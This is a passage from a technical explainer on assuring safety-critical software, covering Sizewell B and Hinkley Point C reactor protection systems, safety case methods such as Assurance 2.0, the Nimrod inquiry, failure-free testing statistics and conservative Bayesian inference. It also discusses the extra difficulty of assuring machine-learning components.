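Two major protection computers with different software raise the same problem on a larger scale. If each has a pfd of 0.001 and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extremely high reliability based on such independence "not believable", because different programmers can make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Their rule of thumb is that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten, which here would mean failure on about one demand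 in 10,000. ONR still describes the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. Where a plant needs more reliability than one computer can provide, ONR normally expects a simple backup without software.

### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

NII applied an early version of this approach to Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. Computers run its primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor when measurements indicate a fault. The system has four channels, any two of which can trigger a protective action. All four run identical software, so they share any fault in the code.

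The reactor protection software was large for such a critical job. A paper quoted on the blog Shape of Code puts it at around 100,000 unique lines of source code, excluding comments and some supporting software. A typical processor held 10,000 to 40,000 lines. Each channel also had around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data, and an error there could be as harmful as one in the code.

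The computers were controversial well before the reactor started. In June 1989 the minister, Michael Spicer, answered a parliamentary question about whether it was wise to rely solely on them. He said that a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). In October 1991 Parliament heard that NII would not consent to using the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, NII wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing.

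The main difficulty was showing that the computers met the pfd of 0.001 that the safety case required, although this was ten times less demanding than 0.0001, the best figure NII thought possible for software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, NII held that nobody could predict by analysis that a program would meet such a target, and that statistical testing was not yet proven enough to show it. NII therefore relied mainly on the quality of the engineering and the checks.

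Nuclear Electric responded with an independent assessment about as large as the development effort of the supplier, Westinghouse. In defence projects, independent assessment might cost only a few per cent of the development budget. The assessors also used different techniques from Westinghouse, so their results could form a separate line of evidence in the safety case.

*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of the work, a static analysis of the existing code. The analysts used MALPAS, a specialist tool for comparing code with a formal description of what it should do. Littlewood and colleagues note that such tools could handle only part of a programming language, so analysts had to either restrict the code or translate it first. Translation was slow and could introduce new errors.

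Another part was dynamic testing, in which engineers ran the system and checked its responses. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992, using apparatus from Rolls-Royce and Associates. At five minutes each, the 4,600 failure-free tests needed to support a pfd of 0.001 with 99% confidence would take about 16 days. The testers also needed a reliable way to decide whether each response was correct, and the tests had to include the different kinds of demand in realistic proportions.

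Littlewood and colleagues concluded from Sizewell and from software experiments that expert scrutiny of code can be very effective at finding faults, but that some classes of fault would be very hard to find this way. Different review techniques seemed to find different types of fault. There was also some evidence from other projects that machine-assisted proofs always revealed discrepancies between a design and its specification. These findings support using a mixture of techniques, but they do not show how many faults would remain after any given mixture. In 1998 the study group was still urging the organisations involved to record their experience of Sizewell "whilst the collective memory remains fresh".

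The reactor's safety also depended on a hard-wired secondary system, whose logic was in its circuits instead of a program. Its target of 0.0001 failures per demand was stricter than the primary system's 0.001. Together the two systems were meant to achieve 0.001 × 0.0001, or one failure in ten million demands. Multiplying the targets was easier to defend than it would have been for two computer systems, because the secondary system was simple and unlikely to share the primary system's faults.

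This division also explains why the secondary system did not have to cover every fault. If a fault is expected once a year and both systems protect against it, both would fail about once in ten million years. For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, the computers alone, with a pfd of 0.001, would achieve the same failure rate.

The number of tests became an issue again with the reactor design for Hinkley Point C in Somerset. ONR records that EDF and the reactor vendor AREVA proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the protection equipment, with up to 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research activity. ONR expected 50,000. The number matters because 5,000 tests without failure support a claimed pfd of about 0.001, while 50,000 support about 0.0001.

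Hinkley Point C also reuses other parts of the Sizewell approach. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reported that the engineering firm Atkins would use MALPAS to assess the protection software, in what would be the largest formal proof completed with the tool. In March 2024, ONR (2024) inspected functional testing of an earlier version of the software in Erlangen, Germany, before the supplier produced the version for delivery to the site.

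### Do the methods deliver the failure rate?

A SIL connects a target failure rate to a set of methods, but the evidence for that connection is weak. Littlewood and colleagues see serious problems in using a system's safety category to predict the reliability of its software. They argue that nobody can measure the "quality" of a program in a way that yields a failure rate, or guarantee a given quality by enforcing procedures. If developers use less rigorous methods for less critical software, the effect on its reliability is generally unpredictable.

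Fewer faults do not necessarily mean fewer failures. Stroud cites an EDF project that achieved a very low density of 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that density, a program of 100,000 lines would contain seven defects. If each defect caused a failure on one demand in a million, with no overlap, the pfd would be 0.000007, better than SIL 4 requires. But if just one of the same seven caused a failure on one demand in 50, the pfd would be at least 0.02, which is only SIL 1.

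Littlewood and colleagues also give the main argument for grading, which is that it is logical to put more effort into finding faults where a failure would do more harm, even if nobody can calculate the improvement. This fits the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and it removes some causes of uncertainty. The argument justifies using SILs to decide how much work to do, but not inferring a pfd from the list of methods that a supplier followed.

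Experience gives some support to rigorous development. Littlewood and colleagues point to software that had run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failure. The US aircraft industry aimed for no more than one failure from design errors in a billion flying hours. It justified this at first by good engineering and process, and only later with figures from the fleet. But these records cover successful systems after approval, and they do not show how the same systems would have performed if developed less rigorously. They are also weak evidence for a new program with different functions.

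A direct test would need measured failure rates for many programs developed at each SIL. At the higher levels, failures should be so rare that researchers would struggle to collect enough of them. ONR has continued to study the issue. It reports that one of its research projects reviewed 52 documents, surveyed practitioners and held two workshops on how nuclear and other high-risk industries credit software reliability.

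For now, ONR manages the uncertainty with cautious limits, two kinds of evidence and, for the most critical functions, a backup that does not use software. Statistical testing gives the most direct evidence for a probability of failure on demand (pfd), but only for values that are practical to test. Claims of a lower pfd rely on judgement about the engineering.

### The two legs and a learned component

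The problem is greater for machine learning. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for ONR, found the regulator's principles strong but said the guidance beneath them needed interpretation for machine learning systems. In its 2026 report, Adelard expects duty holders to use the same two legs and explains why both are weaker for machine learning.

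Production excellence depends on settled good practice, which machine learning largely lacks. Adelard adds that compliance might be of limited benefit even if suitable standards existed. In conventional development, engineers check the design against the requirements and the code against the design, so each stage gives them a chance to find faults from the one before. A trained model has no detailed design that engineers can trace to the numbers inside it. They can still keep careful records of the data, settings and versions in order to reproduce the model, but a reproducible model may still be wrong.

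The second leg loses much of the evidence that static analysis provides. Specialists can examine the ordinary code that runs the model and prove, for example, that it will not crash by dividing by zero, but this does not show whether the model will close the steam valve at the right time. The usual measures of test coverage do not help much either. A neural network typically performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a single test may run nearly every line of its code.

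Independent checkers can often do little more than black-box testing on the trained model itself. With the old program, they could read that it compared the temperature with 150 °C, then test it at 149, 150 and 151 and have good reason to expect correct behaviour at 170. A learned model might combine dozens of readings in a way that nobody can follow, and it may be right for two similar sets of readings but wrong for a set between them. Adelard considers it very unlikely that testing alone could provide the necessary confidence, because a typical learned component has so many possible inputs.

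## How a safety case argues from evidence to a safety claim

Someone has to explain why a hazard log, a test report and a code review together justify using a system, because these documents do not show by themselves that it is safe. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra recall in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that engineers once left most of this explanation out because they took compliance with accepted practice to imply safety. That works for technology that changes slowly, but Adelard and others recommend an explicit argument for newer technology.

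Adelard's method for structuring a safety case is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people have observed, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim.

### A safety case for the steam valve

In the original form of the steam valve example, an ordinary program closes the valve when either thermometer passes 150 °C. The shut-off function is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 500. The table sets out a small safety case for this function, using invented evidence. The last column lists side claims, which are conditions that must hold for a step in the argument to be valid.

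| | Claim | Support | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shut-off function is acceptably safe for this vessel | Claim 2 | The function can cause harm only by failing to close the valve, one failure in 500 meets the site's target, and no further precaution is reasonably practicable |
| 2 | The function fails on at most one demand in 500 | Claims 3, 4 and 5: 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.002 | Nothing else can make the function fail |
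| 3 | The valve sticks on at most one demand in 1,000 | Maintenance records: valves of this model stuck twice in 10,000 demands | This valve has the same working conditions and maintenance |
| 4 | Both thermometers read low on at most one demand in 10,000 | Calibration records: each reads low at most once in 100 demands, and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | The thermometers fail independently |
| 5 | The program fails on at most nine demands in 10,000 | Claim 6 | Claim 7 |
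| 6 | The program passed 5,200 random tests in succession, with no other failures | Test report | The report is complete and accurate |
| 7 | The tests were a fair trial of the program | The tests matched real demands, the testers judged each result correctly, and the site installed the version they tested | Nothing else could have made the results misleading |

A reviewer can start at claim 1 and ask why each claim is true until they reach a document that supports it. The side claims matter as much as the main claims, and in a real case they would need evidence too. For example, claim 1 assumes that closing the valve is harmless, but according to the STPA analysis, closing it is dangerous with one chemical. The duty holder must therefore either keep that chemical out of the vessel and state the restriction in the safety case, or redesign the function.

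Claim 6 includes the words "in succession, with no other failures" because almost any program will eventually pass 5,200 tests if the testers ignore the failures along the way. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a similar case in which an analyst first writes only that the system passed a certain number of tests.

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three types of argument. The addition in claim 2 is deterministic, the inference from test results to claim 5 is probabilistic, and the judgement that no further precaution is reasonably practicable is qualitative. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer them in that order.

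Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, would present the same case with different names and shapes. A claim becomes a goal, an argument becomes a strategy and evidence becomes a solution. GSN users draw goals as rectangles, with arrows running down to whatever supports them, while CAE users draw claims as ellipses, with arrows running up to them. GSN also has a symbol for context, such as a description of the plant. Both notations can be traced to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished a claim from the facts offered for it and the general rule that connects the two. The choice of notation has little effect on the strength of the argument, and Adelard's ASCE software supports both.

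### The five building blocks

If authors can connect claims in any way they like, reviewers may struggle to spot a weak step. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed the structure of real cases and proposed five standard steps. The valve case uses all five.

| Block | What the author does | Use in the valve case | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | Claim 1 | The precise version covers everything that matters in the vague one |
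| Calculation or proof | Works out a result from other claims | Claims 2 and 4 | The formula fits the system |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent | Claims 3 and 5 | The two are equivalent in the respects that matter |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Claim 7 | The parts together cover the whole |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a record to a claim that it directly supports | Claim 6 | The record is trustworthy |

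An author who decomposes a safety claim across two hazards needs at least three parts, one for each hazard alone and one for both together.

Substitution often connects what someone measured to what the duty holder wants to know. This step can fail even when the measurements are accurate. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It had data only on planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the statistician Abraham Wald recognised that planes hit in the engines were less likely to return. He advised putting armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

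Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence incorporation can make the argument recursive, because evidence that a test report is trustworthy may itself need supporting evidence. In practice an assessor has to decide where to stop, usually at general evidence about competent staff and controlled records.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, have developed a stricter version of CAE called Assurance 2.0. In many safety cases, the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, which means that if the smaller claims and the side claim are true, the larger claim must be true too. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that a step which only suggests its conclusion is either fallacious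 or missing a claim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

An engineer might argue that a system is safe because it controls all 12 hazards in the log, but the log might have missed a thirteenth. Adding the side claim "the log contains every hazard" makes the step deductive and gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. The engineer would usually support the side claim with evidence that a competent team had diligently applied a recognised method. This evidence makes the side claim plausible but not certain, so the conclusion is also only plausible.

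Some reasoning recurs across safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing it once as a "theory", a separate argument that experts can review and other authors can reuse. A theory of statistical testing, for example, would list everything that could invalidate a set of tests. The valve case would cite this theory and show that the tests met its conditions.

Anyone who doubts part of the case records the doubt as a defeater. An undercutting defeater, such as "the testers used last year's version of the program", weakens the support for a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a demand on which the program never sent the command. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, but not as false, because a bad test report does not show that the program is unsafe. If the doubt proves justified,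 the team changes the system or the argument. Otherwise, the team records why the doubt was not justified. The team may also accept a doubt it judges negligible.

The search for defeaters ends when confidence in the case is "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. This standard is demanding and hard to check, because a doubt that nobody thought of does not appear in the document.

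Assessors also need to judge how much each piece of evidence contributes. They may be confident in a claim after reading a report only because they were confident beforehand. Confirmation measures compare the two levels of confidence. One, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) ÷ P(C)]

P(C) is the probability an assessor gives claim C before seeing evidence E, and P(C | E) is the probability afterwards. If the assessor moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), the measure is log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.26. A move from 0.9 to 0.99 scores only 0.04, although the assessor ends up more confident. Bloomfield and Rushby call the 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and suggest probing the evidence further. But the score means little without the starting probability, since even conclusive evidence would score only 0.30 from a neutral start.

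Other measures ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. Suppose the testers used a tool to judge the results, and the evidence for the tool is that it worked well on the previous version of the program. If the requirements have since changed, the tool might have done equally well whether or not it is right for the new version. Bloomfield and Rushby score such evidence at zero on a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

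[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

They usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of exact probabilities. The measures also give more weight to varied evidence. After thousands of successful tests, a clean result from static analysis is likely to add more than another successful test, which is already expected.

### Deduction from statistical evidence

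The inference to claim 5 in the valve case is not deductive, because a program that fails more often than nine times in 10,000 could pass 5,200 tests by luck, although the chance is less than 1%. The author can make it deductive by stating the uncertainty in the claim: "we have 99% confidence that the program fails on at most nine demands in 10,000". This follows from the results if the theory of statistical testing is sound and the tests met its conditions. But "acceptably safe" in claim 1 has no percentage attached, so someone must still judge whether 99% is enough, and the new wording makes that judgement visible.

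Doubts about the side claims can matter more than the statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that allows for the argument being wrong:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk without the argument

Suppose the assessors are 99% sure of claim 7, that the tests were a fair trial. If the tests were unfair, their results are not evidence of the pfd, which might be the 0.3 that ONR assumes for a computer without a good case. The overall pfd is 0.99 × 0.0009 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0039. This is more than four times the figure in claim 5, and about three-quarters of it comes from the 1% chance that the tests were unfair.

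Calculating confidence in a whole argument is harder still. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each claim, so 20 claims each held with 95% confidence gave only 36% for the top claim. In 2025 they stopped recommending this method for general use, because it always gave low results and largely ignored the argument's structure. Their new method takes account of why an author has combined the claims. If testing gives assessors 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives them 90%, and the two are independent, the assessors can multiply the doubts (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) to get 99.5% confidence.

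The method still gives odd answers. In the same example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in the side claim that the two kinds of evidence are adequate and independent, which lowers total confidence to about 90%. That is below the 95% from testing alone, although adding static analysis does not make the tests any worse.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier methods by altering their inventors' examples, and found that all 12 could give implausible results. When they cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% in one example, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them as a basis for approving a critical system.

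Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject the argument with the 0.01% claim before calculating anything. This catches glaring weaknesses but does not validate the numbers calculated for arguments that pass. They propose using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a UK safety case involved the RAF Nimrod XV230, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct, a danger that had existed for decades.

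The safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005 was the best opportunity to find the problem, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved generally assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's project team supervised the work poorly and then disposed of the outstanding hazards on inadequate grounds.

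The ministry had also appointed the defence technology company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role and failed to read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check the work, but still indicated that it was satisfied. QinetiQ's involvement therefore gave the ministry no independent check, even though it was a separate company.

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and involving the people who operate the equipment more in writing them. Bishop and Bloomfield had warned in 1998 against treating the safety case as a "bolt-on" accessory, often produced after the system has been built. They recommended developing the argument alongside the design, but the Nimrod was already decades old by then.

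Assurance 2.0 might have made the Nimrod problem more visible. If the team had recorded each open hazard as a defeater, the software would have marked the top claim as unsupported. But people who close hazards without good reason can close defeaters in the same way.

### Confirmation bias and evidence of benefit

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence to the contrary. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead, as analysts do when they search for hazards.

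Bloomfield and Rushby designed defeaters partly to answer this objection. They also suggest that a separate team could write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. The countercase would need only one strong defeater to succeed. Another approach is eliminative argumentation, which means starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and trying to refute every reason for believing it.

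These techniques help only if people look hard for doubts. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that human judgement remains fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Counting defeaters does not solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, without defining how much confidence each one adds. A careless team that found ten defeaters and resolved them all would score 10 out of 10 and appear to have done better than a thorough team that found 30 and resolved 28.

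The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. HSE's evaluation of the offshore regulations relied on the operators' own risk calculations. Major accidents are rare, and governments often introduce safety cases alongside other reforms, as they did after Piper Alpha, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate in accident statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby say that current cases have "served traditional safety-critical systems well", but both helped to develop such cases.

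There is even less evidence for Assurance 2.0. Its developers reported "some success" in training engineers and managers in 2020, and wrote in 2024 that the practical use of defeaters needed further evaluation. Graydon and Holloway's study tested how confidence is calculated, not whether reviewers make better decisions. Researchers could test the latter by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed safety case, with defeaters recorded in only one group's copy, and counting the errors each group finds.

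The better, more limited defence of safety cases is that the duty holder has to decide whether to use the system anyway, and a written argument gives other people something to check. The Nimrod inquiry could establish what each organisation had missed because it had a written argument to check.

### Where the argument fails for a learned component

In their 2021 report, Bloomfield and colleagues provide argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, such as a driverless military transport vehicle. Each template sets out the claims and likely evidence for part of a safety case, and users adapt it to their own system. The top claim is again that the system is acceptably safe. The first step replaces this with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, initially and in the future.

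The side claim is that these requirements capture all the behaviour on which safety depends. The templates divide it into three parts: the requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid, where "valid" means that meeting them makes the risk tolerable and ALARP. A learned component makes the side claim hard to support, even before test results are considered.

A well-defined requirement should be unambiguous, testable and traceable into the design. The template gives the example of a requirement to detect and classify objects in airspace. The possible inputs are too varied for anyone to specify this requirement precisely, and engineers can trace it only to a whole neural network or a large body of training data. Completeness is hard to establish because the available standards for such systems are largely unproven. Validity is also hard to establish because someone has to convert a model's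 performance on trial data into a probability of dangerous failure.

In June 2020, Adelard held a workshop at which experts looked for defeaters to the requirements argument. The table gives four of the defeaters in the final template, with the proposed responses and the doubts that would remain.

| Defeater | Proposed response | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot trace requirements into the model | Test more, and check the effects of each change | Correct answers in tests do not show that the model meets the requirement in every case |
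| Test cases are difficult to derive from the requirements | Review and add test cases, and test at several levels, including field trials | The requirement may still be too vague to show what a correct answer is |
| Nobody can identify all the hazardous events | Use simulation to look for possible accidents | The simulation may omit the conditions that matter |
| Developers cannot find practicable design controls for the model | Add a monitor, limit its use or do not deploy it | The monitor needs its own safety argument |

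Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such responses may reduce the effect of a defeater without removing it. Under Assurance 2.0, someone would have to justify accepting the doubt that remains. Every defeater the workshop experts raised had a place somewhere in the overall case. The report takes this as some assurance about the structure, but the experts may still have missed important doubts.

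The valve case has the same weaknesses if a machine learning model replaces the program that decides when to close the valve. Claim 3, about the valve itself, is unaffected. The test report can still show which tests the model passed, and the site can still confirm that it installed the version the testers used. The change mainly weakens the rest of claim 7. The testers could judge the program's results by comparing a temperature with 150 °C, but to judge the model's results they must establish whether the vessel would have overheated if the valve had stayed open. They must also use test readings that match the plant's future conditions, including any conditions missing from its records. If they cannot show that they have met both requirements, claim 5 loses its support even if the model passes all 5,200 tests.

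*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety arguments for AI have to rely more on induction and statistical inference. One reason is that developers often have no correct answers to test against, so they compare the system with an existing one that nobody formally certified. Bloomfield and Rushby allow inductive steps where strictly necessary, provided the author acknowledges the gap and gives it special attention. In the valve case, the gap is the assumption that past records represent the conditions the vessel will meet. The duty holder would need separate evidence for that assumption, or a safeguard that does not depend on it.

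## What failure-free testing and operation can prove

The safety case for the steam valve used 5,200 consecutive successful tests to support the claim that the program fails on at most nine demands in 10,000. The calculation uses no information about how the program works, so it applies equally to a learned component. But it depends on conditions that are hard to meet with machine learning, and it cannot support claims of very low failure rates for any software.

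### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the program has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so that many passes would not be convincing. Its chance of passing 4,603 is just under 1%. Testers who see 4,603 passes and no failures can therefore reject a pfd of 0.001 or worse with 99% confidence. In general, they can reject a pfd of p or worse at confidence C once:

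(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

| pfd to reject | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

To support a claim that the probability of failure is ten times lower, about ten times as many failure-free tests are needed. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests.

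The 99% means that a program with a pfd of 0.001 or worse would pass fewer than one such trial in 100. It is not the probability that this particular program is good enough. To estimate that, an assessor must also judge how good the program was likely to be before the tests.

If a test fails, the developers may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. The assessor keeps the failure on the record and assumes that the repair made no difference. Under this rule, a claim that needs 4,602 demands if none fail needs a total of 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two.

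### Conditions for a fair trial

The tests must follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If one overheating episode in ten at the plant is a sudden surge, about one test in ten should be a surge too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. They also cited an industrial case in which later operation confirmed predictions from representative tests, so it is sometimes possible to match the profile well enough.

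The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 4,603 in about two and a half minutes, but if they all show the same empty yard, they amount to little more than one test. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how assessors can drop the assumption and account for their doubts about it in the claim.

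Someone or something must judge each result correctly. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, a program with a pfd of 0.002 appears to have one of 0.001, so 4,603 apparent passes support only a pfd of 0.002. For the original valve program, a comparison with 150 °C is enough to judge each result. Adelard expects that people will have to label or review most test cases for a learned component, which is impractical on a large scale. At 30 seconds per picture, one person would need almost ten working weeks to label 46,050 pictures. If that person mislabelled one picture in 200, the labelling errors would be 50 times as common as the failures the trial was meant to detect.

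Finally, the component must stay the same throughout the trial and afterwards. For conventional software, this mostly means keeping good version records.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini considered the aircraft industry's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show that complex software met the limit.

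In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Statistically convincing results would take even longer.

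Faster testing is a solution only for systems that seldom have to act. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 opportunities to fail in a 10-hour mission. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each input can be tested in a tenth of a second. Statistical testing is feasible for reactor protection partly because demands are rare. But realistic tests are seldom as quick as a tenth of a second, and at Sizewell B each one took five minutes.

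Another approach is to test the program, fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with results from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, it would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion to have a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

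Reliability also usually improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

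Software may be extremely reliable, but these arguments show that a record of successes and failures is too short to prove it, and that better statistics cannot supply the missing information. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

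### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually has evidence besides the test results, such as a code review or a record of good work by the same developers. Bayesian inference combines the two. The assessor first uses the other evidence to write down a prior, which gives a probability to every possible value of the pfd. The test results then shift probability towards the values that make those results most likely.

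However, nobody has enough evidence to justify a complete prior. Researchers at City, University of London, several of them also connected with Adelard, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require one. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analyst then finds the prior that is consistent with those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests. The assessor may claim only that level of confidence.

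Suppose an assessor of the valve program is 90% confident, from the way the developers worked, that its pfd is 0.0001 or better. The assessor has no view on where the other 10% of the probability lies, and wants to claim a pfd no worse than 0.001. The worst prior places the 90% at exactly 0.0001, the least favourable value allowed, and the 10% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but tests are least likely to reveal it. A pfd of 0.5 would be far more dangerous, but testing would expose it almost immediately.

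After 1,000 tests without a failure, the two possibilities have these weights:

good program: 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.814

bad program: 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.037

The surviving confidence is 0.814 ÷ (0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7%. The next table repeats the calculation for assessors with weaker initial beliefs.

| Initial confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 or better | Confidence in 0.001 after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for 99% confidence in 0.001 |
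|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 2,663 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 5,103 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7,543 |

Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the number of tests needed by about 40% from the simple formula's 4,603. An assessor with weak prior evidence needs more tests than the formula requires, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption it can about the unexplained doubt.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Suppose the first assessor, after the same 1,000 passes, wants to know the chance that the next 1,000 demands will all succeed. The most conservative prior now puts the 10% at a pfd of about 0.0008, which would have satisfied the earlier claim, and gives a chance of 88%. A program with a higher pfd would probably have failed already, and one with a lower pfd would be less likely to fail in the next 1,000 demands.

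Salako and Muhammad also tested how much a seemingly neutral prior can affect the result. A uniform prior treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under it, 4,602 demands without a failure justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of pfd, and assumed the worst within each range. For this claim and two others, the number of failure-free demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 52,000. It rose because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on very poor programs, which testing soon rules out, while the worst-case priors move that weight to low failure rates that testing is slow to detect.

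If the assessor's only firm belief is that the program may be free of faults, a single failure disproves it, and no later run of successes can support any claim about future demands. To make such a claim after a failure, the assessor needs separate evidence that the program is very reliable even though it is imperfect.

The method makes the assessor's assumptions visible, but the limits identified by Littlewood and Strigini, and by Butler and Finelli, remain. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that an ultra-high reliability claim would still need prior beliefs strong enough to dominate the result. In the valve example, the conclusion depends on the initial 90%, and there is little evidence that anyone can convert good development practice into a figure like that.

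The prior is even harder to justify for learned components, because an assessor who cannot read the model or rely on established good practice has less evidence to base it on. The calculation can still be done. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako used conservative Bayesian inference in 2020 to bound the reliability of a binary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups.

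### When the mix of inputs changes

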